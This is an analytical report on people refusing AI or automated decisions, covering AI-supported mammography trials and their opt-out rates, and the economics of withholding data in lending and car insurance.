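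Individual refusals may matter most for dialects and slang, which people use more in posts than in newspapers. Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) gives dialects, colloquialisms and local knowledge as reasons for training on Europeans' posts. Meta has a commercial interest in this argument, but it is plausible. If half the people who post in a dialect objected, a model might work less well for the other half.

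The noyb survey suggests that a low objection rate would hardly change the balance between men and women in Meta's training data, but that requiring consent could change it a great deal. This rough estimate assumes that equal numbers of men and women use Meta's apps and that they post equally often. If one in ten of the people who don't want the training objected, 7.6% of women and 5.5% of men would opt out, and women would still have written 49.4% of the remaining posts. If all of them objected, women would have written 35%. If Meta had asked for consent and only the people who wanted the training had agreed, women's share would have been 29%.

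Meta could test how objections affect its models without using any objector's posts. It could measure how objectors differ from other users in age, sex, region and language, then compare models trained with and without the posts of a matching group who did not object. This method would miss differences that Meta does not record, such as how much people distrust the company, but it would show whether objections are reducing the amount of text from a particular region or language.

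## Breast screening with and without AI

Women who go for breast screening in parts of Sweden and the United Kingdom have been able to refuse the use of AI in reading their scans. Because they were refusing AI's part in a decision about their health, their choices are better evidence about opting out of AI decisions than the choices of people who withheld cookies, medical records or posts. The evidence is still somewhat indirect. In the studies that counted refusals, a radiologist read every scan and people decided who needed more tests, so the decisions were not strictly automated. The women who refused were also declining to take part in a study, and some may have objected to that more than to the AI.

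### One radiologist or two

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. In many European countries and in Australia, two specialists, usually radiologists, read each one, which is called double reading. If they disagree, a third reader or a small meeting decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite an analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Double reading takes a lot of work, most of it on the roughly 99% of scans that show no cancer, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

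AI can do the second reading of a scan, with people settling any disagreement between the software and the first radiologist. It can sort scans by risk, so that two radiologists read the suspicious ones and one reads the rest. It can also check scans that two radiologists have already cleared, which finds extra cancers but adds work.

### The 172 women who refused

The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested using AI to sort scans at four screening sites from April 2021 to December 2022. Software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of scans expected at each score. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists saw the score, and on scans that scored 8 or more they could also see marks over suspicious areas after first looking without them. In the comparison group, two radiologists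 read every scan without AI. The score alone therefore determined how many radiologists would routinely read a woman's scan, but a radiologist still decided whether to recall her.

Women learned about the trial from their invitation letter and a text-message reminder, which linked to a website with the details. The Swedish ethics authority did not require written consent, so the system was opt-out. A woman could opt out at her appointment, and two radiologists would read her scan as usual. Of the 106,106 women who came for screening, 172 (0.16%) opted out, according to Jampel (2025), in *AI Screening Accuracy in MASAI Trial Reduced Screen-Reading Time for Mammography*. The opt-out rate for medical records in England is about 35 times as high.

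The figure could understate how many women objected. Some probably never read about the trial, and others may have read about it and said nothing. Any women who skipped screening because they disliked the idea of AI would also be missing from both the 172 and the 106,106. A researcher could look for them by comparing attendance at the four sites, before and after the letters changed, with attendance elsewhere in Sweden.

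British studies found slightly higher rates. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports that 93 of 17,421 women in Aberdeen (0.5%) opted out of a study in which AI checked scans that radiologists had cleared. Their invitation letters came with an information sheet, answers to common questions and instructions for opting out, which may be why more of them did. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 43 women opted out of a London study with 10,878 cases, or about 0.4%. The AI in that study had no effect on anyone's care, so these women were only refusing to let software process their scans.

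### What the trial found

MASAI mainly tested whether screening with AI would miss more cancers. Its researchers counted interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's final screening. The final results are in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, and the reading counts are from an earlier analysis of the first 80,000 women by Lång and colleagues.

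| Result | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Readings per woman | 1.16 | 2.08 |

The number of readings per woman exceeds one or two because it includes consensus meetings. AI cut the readings by 44%. The design should produce a cut of about 45%, because if one radiologist reads 90% of scans and two read the other 10%, the average is 1.1 readings instead of 2.

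The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more with AI. The researchers set out to show that AI would not raise the number by more than 20%, and the result met that test. The higher share of cancers found at screening is unlikely to be due to chance.

### The EDITH trial in the UK

The UK is running a larger trial, EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), which plans to include 660,000 women at about 30 screening centres. Each centre will use one AI product, allocated at random, and each day's clinic will follow one of three methods: two people read the scans, AI replaces the second reader, or AI sorts the scans so that one person reads those it rates low-risk and two read the rest. The trial's public registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect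 cancer in the UK breast screening programme* (2025), describes this design.

Women can opt out by phone, by email or at the appointment. According to the University of Warwick's *Participant Information Sheet*, two experts will then read their scans without AI, and the researchers will leave their data out of the results. A woman who opts out after her appointment can have her data removed, but if AI has already helped to read her scan, that can't be undone.

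The researchers plan to report the opt-out rate and the reasons women give, and to interview a few of them. About 1,100 of the 660,000 women would opt out at MASAI's rate, and about 3,500 at Aberdeen's.

If a woman has registered for the NHS's national data opt-out, EDITH will not collect her data, but AI may still read her scan. To avoid the AI as well, she has to tell the screening centre. If 5.6% of the women have registered, as in England's population as a whole, EDITH will lose the data of about 37,000 women, at least ten times as many as are likely to refuse the AI.

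Suppose that 6% of women are missing in total and that they have cancer twice as often as the others. If radiologists find 9.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the data, as they did in Aberdeen, the selection formula gives an error of 0.06 × (9.7 − 19.4), or about −0.6 per 1,000. That is more than half of the one extra cancer per 1,000 that EDITH is designed to detect. The comparison between methods should still be valid, though, because women won't know which method their clinic is using. Those who refuse should therefore leave all three groups in similar numbers and lower all three detection rates by similar amounts.

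Refusals are more likely to make results unreliable for small groups. EDITH will report outcomes by ethnicity and income as well as overall. Kelly and colleagues tested their AI on 115,973 past mammograms, but there were too few cancers among women of mixed ethnicity and women from the most deprived areas to establish whether it was as sensitive as a radiologist for them. If women in those groups also refuse AI more often, EDITH's researchers may not be able to tell whether it works as well for those who accept it.

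### What each refusal costs

In the MASAI trial, a woman whose scan went through the AI system needed 1.16 readings on average and one who refused needed about 2.08, so each refusal added about 0.92 of a reading. The 172 refusals together added at most about 160 readings, while AI saved 48,444 in the half of the trial that used it.

Let *q* be the share of women who refuse. They save the programme nothing, and everyone else saves it 44%, so:

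saving = 44% × (1 − *q*)

The last column of the table shows how much more reading the radiologists would have to do than if nobody refused.

| Share who refuse | Saving in readings | Extra reading compared with no refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16% (MASAI) | 43.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.5% (Aberdeen) | 43.8% | 0.4% |
| 5.6% (NHS records) | 41.5% | 4% |
| 20% | 35.2% | 16% |
| 50% | 22.0% | 39% |

If a fifth of women refuse AI, most of the saving in work remains, so refusals alone are a poor reason not to use it. But a programme that had already cut its staff to match the 44% saving would have 16% more work than planned, and when radiologists are already busy, a small extra load can make waits much longer.

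The number of readings is also an imperfect measure of reader time. The AI in MASAI mostly removed readings of low-risk scans, which are probably the quickest. Kelly and colleagues calculated that if AI replaced the second reader at five British screening services, readings would fall by 46%, but arbitration readings would rise by 60% because the software and the radiologist disagreed more often than two people did. Reader time would fall by 32%. If a fifth of women refused AI, the saving would be about 26%. In the main design that de Vries and colleagues modelled, the saving was 31% if one person settled each disputed case and 19% if three did.

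Programmes would need a human alternative to AI even if nobody refused it. In Aberdeen, the software could not read about a tenth of the mammograms it received, and that proportion was about 20 times the proportion of women who refused AI. In EDITH, the researchers expect the same problem with some breast implants and with non-standard images, and two people will read those scans. Women who refuse AI can therefore join an existing route, which is cheaper than setting one up for them.

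### Women who had to pay for AI

In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, and insurers have generally not paid extra for AI. Ten groups of American clinics offered AI as an opt-in extra that women paid for themselves. If a woman enrolled, software checked her mammogram, and a second radiologist reviewed it when the software and the first radiologist disagreed. *Patient Self-Pay for AI-Driven Enhanced Review Program in Screening Mammography*, an abstract from DeepHealth, which sells the software, reports that 23% of the 747,604 women screened over 12 months enrolled, and that enrollment rose to 33% in the last month.

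77% of these women went without AI, compared with the 0.16% who refused it in MASAI. The Swedish women got it free unless they objected, while the American women had to agree and pay, so the difference doesn't show that Americans distrust AI far more. Many of the 77% may have objected only to the price.

Radiologists found 5.95 cancers per 1,000 women enrolled in the paid AI programme and 4.15 per 1,000 women who were not, a difference of 43%. Much of this is selection bias, because women with reason to worry about breast cancer are more likely to pay for an extra check. *Women Pay for AI to Boost Mammogram Findings* (2024), a release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that the researchers attributed 21 of the 43 points to the AI programme and 22 to higher-risk women enrolling. The release does not explain how they made the split, and the two presenting researchers it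 names, Haslam and Sorensen, work for DeepHealth.

A later study, ASSURE, avoided the problem of who enrols by giving the AI to every woman at no charge. Radiologists found 5.6 cancers per 1,000 in 208,891 scans with AI and 4.6 per 1,000 in 370,692 scans without it, a 21.6% increase, according to The ASCO Post's *Large AI Breast Cancer Screening Trial Increases Detection Rate by 20%*. This is very close to the 21 points in the earlier estimate, but the match is less reassuring because Sorensen also co-wrote this study and is chief science officer of RadNet, DeepHealth's parent company. The researchers also did not assign women to AI at random, so the two sets of scans may differ in other ways.

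Selection also exaggerated the increase in false alarms with AI. In the paid programme, radiologists recalled 10.9% of enrolled women and 8.8% of the others. In ASSURE, the recall rates were 11.1% with AI and 10.6% without. A clinic that compared its paying customers with everyone else would have overstated both the benefit of AI and the extra recalls.

Price and presentation affect whether women accept an AI reading. Baird and colleagues asked 2,534 American women whether they would pay for one, and AuntMinnie's *Accuracy, ads influence women's willingness to pay for AI mammography* reports that 24.4% would at $50, 17.1% at $200 and 13.4% at $500. The information they saw mattered about as much. Of the women who saw a good accuracy rate, 25.3% would pay, compared with 14.2% of those who saw a good error rate and 7% of those who saw a poor one.

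Even a small fee keeps some women from getting a better scan. Researchers in California found that use of 3D mammography rose from 83.7% to 91.5% after a $45 charge was removed, with gains especially among underserved patients, according to HealthDay's *Removing out-of-pocket fee boosts rates of digital breast mammography* (2025). Charging for an AI reading could create a two-tier service in which some women go without AI because of the fee, even though they never meant to opt out.

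### What women say they would do

Surveys predict far more refusal than the trials found. In *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025) asked 802 Australians to choose between pairs of invented screening programmes that differed in the AI's role, its accuracy, its owner and the wait for results. The analysis put 42% of them in a group that was strongly against AI. After each choice, the researchers asked respondents whether they would attend the programme they had chosen, and 12% always said no. This share is about 75 times the opt-out rate in MASAI.

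Among people who had been screened before, the model predicted that attendance would be 5.3% lower if AI replaced one radiologist than if both radiologists stayed and saw the AI's results. It also predicted that attendance would be 21.9% lower if programmes used AI at its current accuracy than if they waited until it beat every radiologist. Pearce and colleagues based current accuracy on a 2019 comparison in which AI was better than 62% of radiologists. More recent software does better, so the 21.9% figure is probably too high.

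Surveys also ask questions that few people would face in a clinic. Respondents have to give an answer, whereas women in MASAI took part unless they opted out. Pearce and colleagues warn that such stated preferences may not match what people would do, and note that few women have dropped out of real trials.

The largest difference may be that at least one radiologist looked at every scan in MASAI, whereas sorting in the Australian experiment meant that no radiologist would look at scans the software rated very low risk. People would accept this only if their results came 21 days sooner, which is impossible because the usual wait is two weeks.

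Other surveys also suggest that women object more to removing the radiologist than to adding AI. Ozcan, Dogan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 518 women at a Texas clinic for *Patient Perception of Artificial Intelligence Use in Interpretation of Screening Mammograms*. Of these, 4.4% would accept AI alone and 71% preferred it as a second reader. Only 15% of the clinic's patients took part, so the results may not represent the rest. *Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence* surveyed 1,534 breast clinic patients, and 66% wanted a radiologist to review their mammogram even if AI proved more accurate.

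MASAI's 0.16% is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if programmes removed the radiologist, which researchers are already testing. In a study published in March 2026, no radiologist read the two thirds of mammograms that the software rated low risk. The cancer detection rate rose by 15% and the recall rate by nearly as much, according to Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. A woman who gets the all-clear this way has received an automated decision in the strict sense. Refusal would also create more work for radiologists, since each low-risk woman who refused would need two readings instead of none.

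The surveys suggest which women would be most likely to refuse. In Texas, women educated beyond college had about twice the odds of agreeing to an AI reading as those with less education, and Black women had 62% lower odds than white women. Black and Hispanic women were also more worried that the AI would be biased.

Consent rules could widen the gap. Of the Texas respondents, 74% thought clinics should ask permission before using AI, which is close to opt-in. Norway's AI screening trial asks women for written consent, according to the Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *Consent to study participation AIMS Norway*. Judging by the South Australian vaccination trial, requiring written consent will probably enrol fewer women than MASAI's method and over-represent educated women.

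### When the human alternative finds fewer cancers

A woman who refused AI in MASAI received the standard care that Swedish women had always received, with two radiologists reading her mammogram instead of one. Her screening took 1.8 times as much reading and, on the trial's results, had a 73.8% chance of finding a cancer if she had one, compared with 80.5% with AI. Under the White House's Blueprint, nobody should suffer a disadvantage for choosing a human, but hiring more staff or shortening the queue would not remove this disadvantage.

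The size of the disadvantage depends on how the extra cancers would have developed if they had not been found. Gommers and colleagues' rates imply that screening found cancer in about 340 women in the AI group and 260 in the other, a difference of roughly 75 before rounding. Yet the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have come to light before the next screening. Finding some of them early will have made treatment easier. Others may have been growing so slowly that they would never have caused harm, in which case those women had treatment they didn't need. The next round of screening would help to distinguish these cases, because cancers that AI had found early should then be less common in the AI group.

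The extra detection is fairly consistent between countries. In MASAI it is about 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives increases from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 in Denmark and from 5.7 to 6.7 in Germany, and in Aberdeen the gain was one per 1,000. On these figures, a woman who refuses has between a one in 1,000 and a one in 700 chance of missing a cancer diagnosis at that screening. For MASAI's 172 refusers, the expected number of missed diagnoses is about 0.2, so refusing most likely made no difference to any of them. If a fifth of the 660,000 women in a national programme refused, the expected number would be at least 130.

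Refusing AI may also change a woman's risk of a false alarm, depending on the system. In MASAI, the rates were nearly the same, at 1.5% with AI and 1.4% without. In Denmark, the rate fell from 2.4% to 1.6% after AI was introduced, so women who refused it there would face a higher risk of a false alarm and a lower chance of having a cancer detected.

### What a woman needs to know to refuse

Many women do not know what they would be choosing between. Only 21% of Pearce and colleagues' respondents knew that two radiologists read each mammogram in Australia, and 76% of the Texas respondents knew little or nothing about AI. A woman who thinks only one radiologist reads her scan can't know that AI might replace the second, or that refusing AI would bring the second back.

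She also needs to know how AI is likely to affect her own result. The University of Warwick tells women in EDITH that some studies have found more cancers with AI and that it may lead to more recalls, but gives no figures. The information sheet could include MASAI's interim figures in a sentence or two. For every 1,000 women, radiologists with AI found about six cancers and two radiologists without it found about five, with 15 false alarms in each group. The sheet would also have to explain that some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. Given the results of the American payment experiment, it should present accuracy and errors together, because accuracy alone and errors alone push women in different directions.

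Vagueness about the effect of refusing AI is somewhat justified during a trial, because the researchers don't yet know whether AI will help in Britain. It will be less justified if EDITH finds a clear benefit and the NHS adopts AI as routine. If a clinic then presented refusal as a mere preference, without mentioning the difference in detection, it would be leaving out the fact most likely to change a woman's mind.

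EDITH changed its information for participants while women were deciding. The University of Warwick's *Participant Information Sheet* (2026) of 19 May promised that at least two human experts would make the final decisions about cancer detection, and that women's data would not leave the UK. The later version promises that at least one expert will look at each image, and says that the AI companies may get access to the data from outside the UK to check their products. The new wording on readers is closer to how sorting works, because one person reads a scan that the software rates low risk. But a woman who accepted AI in May because two people would decide has a reason to reconsider, and the software may already have read her scan by then.

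EDITH only lets women refuse the AI entirely, so a woman who objects only to losing the second radiologist has to give up the AI as well. On average, the Australians preferred two specialists who could both see the AI's results to every other arrangement. That is a reasonable choice for a woman who wants the most thorough check, but it saves the programme no reading. If half of all women asked for it, MASAI's saving in reading would fall from 44% to 22%, the same as if they had refused AI entirely.

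## Refusing automated checks in lending and insurance

A borrower who refuses a credit check may give the lender a clue about whether he will repay, because people with good records have more to gain from showing them. Lenders and insurers can respond by raising their prices, so refusing may cost money even if there is no fee for it. In breast screening, by contrast, a woman who refuses AI gives the radiologist no clue about whether she has cancer.

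Most of the evidence is indirect because it comes from people who withheld bank records or driving data from companies that still used software to set their prices. Two studies come closer to the question by comparing loans approved by people with loans approved by software, but the applicants did not choose who would decide.

### From a score to an offer

About 90% of American car loans start at the dealer, who can send the buyer's application to several lenders. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) describes how each lender prices the loan. The lender gets a credit bureau report on the applicant's borrowing history, usually with a FICO score, which condenses that history into one number. It then calculates its own score and puts the applicant in a risk tier. The price depends on the tier and the terms of the deal, such as the size of the loan compared with the value of the car.

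Software approves the application, rejects it or refers it to a credit analyst. It refers cases that fall outside its approval thresholds and cases with conflicting data, such as a Social Security number that does not match the address. The analyst can't fully see how the software weighed the application, and she makes a fresh assessment. She may ask the dealer to clear up a discrepancy, or approve the loan on condition that the buyer finds a co-signer, pays more up front or picks a cheaper car.

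Many lenders therefore already have people who review applications that the software can't settle, but this review isn't meant for applicants who ask for a person. Khoei's data cover 2018 to 2022, when Fifth Third Bank underwrote every car loan by hand and Nissan's finance company more than half, while Capital One and Ford Credit relied almost entirely on software. At Nissan, analysts could add someone who refused the automated decision to their existing caseload. If an applicant withholds only some of her data, the software still decides, but with less information. She will probably get no offer if she won't let the lender see her credit report, or if she refuses the automated decision and the lender has no analysts.

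### When a score counts as a decision

Lenders often buy scores from another company, so it can be unclear who made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled on SCHUFA, a private company that sells German banks scores predicting whether a person will repay. Members of the public had objected to the scoring and gone to court when a data protection commissioner refused to act. The court held that if banks give a score a determining role in granting credit, the score is itself an automated decision, which the GDPR prohibits in principle (CJEU press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices*, 2023). Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, quotes the test as whether the company using the score "draws strongly" on it.

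If a bank employee signs every rejection letter but always follows the credit score, her signature doesn't make the decision a human one under the CJEU's SCHUFA ruling. Both SCHUFA, which produces the score, and the bank have to comply with the rules on automated decisions. The prohibition on such decisions has exceptions, and the CJEU left it to a court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law contained a valid one.

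The ruling limits how much weight a bank can give a score, but the bank can still consider it. A bank whose staff weigh the score against payslips and savings, and sometimes overrule it, is probably not making an automated decision. A German who refuses automated scoring may therefore get a human reviewer who sees the same score.

A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned a phone contract costing €10 a month. An Austrian mobile operator had turned a customer down because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which did not properly explain it to her. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) reports that the credit assessor must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result could help. A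 company that considers the explanation a trade secret has to show it to a regulator or court, which will weigh the two sides' interests. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling that May and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

Such an explanation also helps an applicant decide whether to ask for a human reviewer. If she learns that someone else's unpaid bill lowered her score, a reviewer can correct the mistake. But if the reason was her income, the reviewer will see the same income and may well make the same decision.

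### How silence becomes bad news

In 1981 the economists Grossman and Milgrom each analysed what happens when people can prove their quality but don't have to. Their reasoning leads to what economists call unravelling, in which the people with the best evidence show it and everyone else comes under pressure to follow.

Suppose there are three equal groups of borrowers, with default risks of 2%, 6% and 10%. The borrowers know their own risk and can prove it by sharing their bank records. To keep the sums simple, the lender charges borrowers it can't tell apart the same price, equal to their average risk.

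| Who shares data | Price for those who share | Price for those who don't |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 6% |
| The safest group | 2% | 8% |
| The safest and middle groups | 2% or 6% | 10% |

The safest borrowers share their data first, because that cuts their price from 6% to 2%. The average price for the remaining two groups is now 8%, so the middle group can save 2 points by sharing too. After that, only the riskiest borrowers have a reason to withhold their data, and the lender charges anyone who does so 10%.

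Suppose one of the safest borrowers doesn't want to hand over her bank records. On a €10,000 loan she pays €1,000 instead of €200, although her risk hasn't changed. The riskiest borrowers also pay more, 10% instead of 6%, without having done anything differently. Each person who shares her records raises the price for those who don't, which is a privacy externality that works through prices.

### What can stop the chain

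Unravelling depends on how much people dislike sharing their records. Suppose they dislike it as much as paying 3 points more. The safest group still shares, because it saves 4 points. The middle group would save only 2, so it doesn't share, and the price for people who don't share stops at 8%. But if the market has already unravelled, the same dislike won't reverse it. A middle borrower who stopped sharing would pay 10%, which is worse than sharing and paying 6%, because the dislike of sharing makes that only as bad as paying 9%. How many people share can therefore depend on how many were already sharing.

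People also need to know their own risk. A borrower who doesn't know which group she belongs to expects an equal chance of paying 2%, 6% or 10% if she shares. That averages 6%, the same rate she would pay if nobody shared, so she gains nothing by being the first to share.

A law could also forbid lenders to treat a refusal to share data as a sign of higher risk. Suppose the lender had to charge everyone who withheld data 6%, the average for all borrowers. The safest group would share and pay 2%, and the other two groups would pay 6% even though their average risk is 8%. To break even, the lender would have to add about 1.3 points to every price, so the safest borrowers would pay 3.3% and the rest 7.3%. The ban would protect people who refuse by charging more to those who share, and it would be hard to sustain, because a rival that lent only to people who shared could offer the safest borrowers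 2%.

People who withhold their data fare better in ordinary shopping, where the data show how much a customer wants a product, according to the model in *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (2019). Firms assume that silent customers have a strong preference, but voluntary sharing makes firms compete harder, so even silent customers pay less than they would if nobody could share. Loans are different because a risky borrower costs the lender more, and competition can't remove that cost.

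### Borrowers who share their bank records

Open banking lets customers tell their bank to share their account data with another company, such as a lender. In *Open Banking and Customer Data Sharing*, Nam tested whether safer borrowers are more likely to share their data. She analysed 2.3 million loan applications made between 2018 and 2022 to Auxmoney, a German online lender whose software scores every applicant. Applicants could choose to share four months of bank transactions. The website told them the average discount for sharing and warned that the data could also lead to a rejection or a higher rate.

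About 8% shared. The rate rose from 4% in 2018 to around 15% in 2021, so any unravelling of this market was slow. Nam matched sharers to non-sharers by age, income, credit score, year and how they had applied. The table shows how the sharers' outcomes differed, by credit score.

| Credit score | Approval rate | Interest rate | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest (A–D) | +1.5 points | −2.3 points | −1.7 points |
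| E–G | +8.5 points | −2.1 points | −2.3 points |
| H–K | +11.7 points | −1.4 points | −2.6 points |
| Lowest (L–M) | +3.8 points | −0.6 points | too few loans to tell |

The lower default rates fit the theory, which predicts that among people who look alike to a lender, the safer ones will share. Nam also found that applicants with the lowest credit scores were about 30% more likely to share than those with the highest. This can fit the theory too, because scores predicted default less accurately for people with low scores. Someone with a poor score and healthy finances therefore had more reason to share than someone whose score was already good.

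These figures are a poor estimate of what a typical refuser would gain by sharing. People shared because they expected it to help, and the matching can't account for what they knew about their own finances. Nam found much the same results among people who first applied without sharing their bank records and then reapplied with them. That rules out fixed differences between people, but those who reapplied presumably also thought the records would help. An applicant who withheld her records because they showed gambling would probably do worse by sharing them.

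Nam found that refusing modestly reduced applicants' chances of approval. The selection formula from the first section may explain why the effect was small. If 8% of applicants share and their default rate is 2 percentage points lower than that of the rest, the average default rate among those who refuse is only 0.08 × 2, or 0.16 points, higher than the average for all applicants. If a quarter share, the difference is half a point. A lender can't infer much from a refusal when 92% of applicants refuse, so refusing should reduce an applicant's chances more as it becomes rarer.

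The cost would also fall on borrowers who are not risky. Women were 5% less likely than men to share their data, and a 48-year-old was 25% less likely than a 38-year-old. Nam notes that earlier studies found women and older people more concerned about privacy. If sharing became the norm, lenders could end up charging these groups more because they are more careful about privacy.

Another worry was that the lender would use the bank records to estimate the highest interest rate each borrower would accept, and so charge people who shared their records more than others with the same risk. Nam found that among borrowers who paid the same rate, those who shared defaulted about as often as those who didn't, which suggests that the lender set rates mainly based on risk.

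### Could everyone end up worse off?

*Open Banking* (He, Huang and Zhou, 2022) shows in theory how open banking could hurt every borrower, even though each one decides whether to share their data. Before open banking, a bank can see its customers' transactions, while an online lender has better software but less data. Once customers share their data, the online lender may become much better than the bank at spotting people who won't repay. The bank then has to worry that any borrower it wins is one the online lender has turned down. It makes fewer offers, so the online lender can charge more, even to safe borrowers.

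In this model, people who share pay more because competition has weakened, and people who refuse pay more because lenders take refusal as a sign of poor credit. People who value privacy too much to ever share can only lose or break even. The effect can disappear if several online lenders are equally good or if the banks catch up.

Nam's results don't contradict this. She compared people who shared with people who refused at one lender, whereas He and colleagues compare both groups with how they fared before open banking. A borrower who shares could pay 2 points less than a refuser and still pay more than before open banking. Testing the theory would require data on what rival banks offered before and after their customers could share.

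### Drivers who accept monitoring

Many car insurers offer drivers a discount for letting a device or phone app record how they drive. Consumers' Checkbook's *Should You Let Your Insurer Invade Your Privacy* reports that the discount can be as much as 30% or 40%, though drivers the insurer considers risky may get none. In *Buying Data from Consumers* (2021), Jin and Vasserman studied such a programme at a large American insurer, using records of more than a million customers from 2012 to 2016. The programme was opt-in, and the insurer monitored drivers only briefly.

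Drivers who opted in to monitoring made 30% fewer claims while the insurer was monitoring them than they did afterwards, so the monitoring seems to have changed how they drove. Even after the monitoring ended, they were safer than drivers who had not joined. An insurer that compared the two groups during the programme would overestimate how safe the volunteers normally were, because part of the difference would come from being monitored.

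Safer drivers volunteered for monitoring, but this did not push everyone else to accept it. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average customer would pay $93 to avoid being monitored. *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, suggests that the figure could reflect concern for privacy or the effort of driving more carefully. Suppose three equal groups of drivers cost an insurer $450, $600 and $750 per driver a year, and the insurer charges the average cost of those it can't tell apart. The safest group accepts monitoring because its price falls from $600 to $450, a saving of more than $93. The other two groups then pay $675 each. The middle group would save only $75 by accepting monitoring, so it refuses, and monitoring spreads no further.

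In Jin and Vasserman's model, the monitoring programme produced a total gain of about $13 per driver per year, after subtracting the profits that rival insurers lost when their safer customers left. About two thirds of the gain came from safer driving and the rest from more accurate prices. Volunteers got lower premiums, though the insurer could keep part of the saving because no competitor had seen their driving data. Drivers' general reluctance to join protected those who refused, because the insurer could not treat refusal as a reliable sign of bad driving.

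Jin and Vasserman calculate that the insurer could earn more by giving larger discounts for joining or by adding a surcharge for refusing. Either method can create the same incentive, but a surcharge costs refusers more. If the normal premium is $600, refusers still pay $600 under a $100 discount for joining, but they pay $700 under a $100 surcharge, and joining only spares a driver the increase. The calculation favoured larger discounts, which would attract many more drivers and raise the total gain to about $21 per driver, but the insurer would then pass on less of the savings to drivers who turned out to be safe.

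If a law made the insurer share its driving data with rivals, it would have to compete for the safe drivers it had found. The model predicts that those drivers would pay lower premiums, but that the insurer would invest less in monitoring, leaving customers worse off overall. This prediction depends on how the model represents insurers' decisions, and is less certain than the finding that safer drivers volunteered.

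### Deleting a record for everyone

Unravelling depends on people being able to choose whether to show their data. A regulator or an industry can remove that choice by deleting the data, so that withholding it no longer sets anyone apart. In 2017 American credit bureaus stopped reporting court judgments over unpaid debts and all other public records except bankruptcies. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* measured what happened to people who had such a record and people who never did.

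A year after the deletion, people with a deleted record were 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card and 0.5 points more likely to have a car loan. Their credit card limits rose by 6%, and so did their card debt. These gains are modest, and the extra debt could burden people who struggled to repay in the past.

The people who lost out had a clean history and were in parts of the market where public records had been common. Credit shifted from them to people with a clean history in parts where records had been rare. Suppose that 20% of people with a record default, and 5% of people without one. In a group where a fifth of people have a record, the average default rate is 8%, and after the deletion a lender has to treat everyone as an 8% risk. In a group where only 2% have a record, the average is 5.3%. A person with a clean history is a 5% risk in both groups but now looks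 much riskier to the lender in the first.

The deletion made these people pay for a risk they could previously have shown they did not pose. Open banking would let them show this again by sharing their transactions. If enough of them did, lenders could start to treat the others as likely to have had a record, and the deletion would protect fewer people.

### A human underwriter or software

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) describes an experiment that bears on what a borrower gets by persuading a lender to let a person decide. From 2013, one of the ten largest American car lenders randomly sent about half of its applications to software and half to its underwriters. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealers led to 140,000 loans.

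The software's loans were 10.2% more profitable than the underwriters' and 6.8% less likely to default. That is a difference of 1.6 percentage points, which implies default rates of about 21.9% for the software's loans and 23.5% for the underwriters'. But the underwriters charged 0.44 points less interest. Differences in credit scores, type of car and similar traits explain some of that gap, and adjusting for them shrinks it to 0.29 points, or at most $58 in the first year of a $20,000 loan.

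So a borrower who refused the automated check at this lender could expect a slightly cheaper loan and, on average, a slightly higher risk of failing to repay it. The lender would lose money, partly because several lenders were bidding for the same customers, which gave underwriters a motive to offer low rates. The lender made it harder and more expensive to borrow more than 125% of a car's value, and underwriters approved an unusual number of risky loans just under that limit. Among loans just under the limit, those the software approved were 8 percentage points (38%) less likely to default within three years than those underwriters approved.

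These results cover only loans that borrowers took out, so they can't show whether a person is more likely than software to approve a given applicant. The published version of *Rise of the Machines* adds that people and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did worse on risky and complex ones. Asking for a human therefore made little difference to a safe borrower with a simple application. It mattered more for riskier applicants, who may also have more reason to ask if they expect the software to reject them.

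### Underwriting in the pandemic

Software learns from past loans, so it may do badly when the economy changes suddenly. Khoei tested this on nearly 180,000 car loans from Nissan's and Volkswagen's finance companies between 2018 and 2022. Both companies automated more decisions above certain credit scores. At Nissan, for example, the chance that software would decide jumped by 16 percentage points at a score of 720. People just above and just below such a threshold are otherwise similar, so Khoei could compare software with underwriters without assuming that both saw the same mix of applicants.

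Before the pandemic the two did about equally well. For loans made after it began, Khoei estimates that the software's were 14.3 percentage points more likely to default within three years, which is surprisingly large given that only 2.7% of all loans in the comparison defaulted in that time. The estimate covers only the roughly 8% of loans near the thresholds whose treatment depended on which side the applicant fell, so its direction is more believable than its size. A separate comparison between lenders also found that those relying entirely on software did worse than those that used both.

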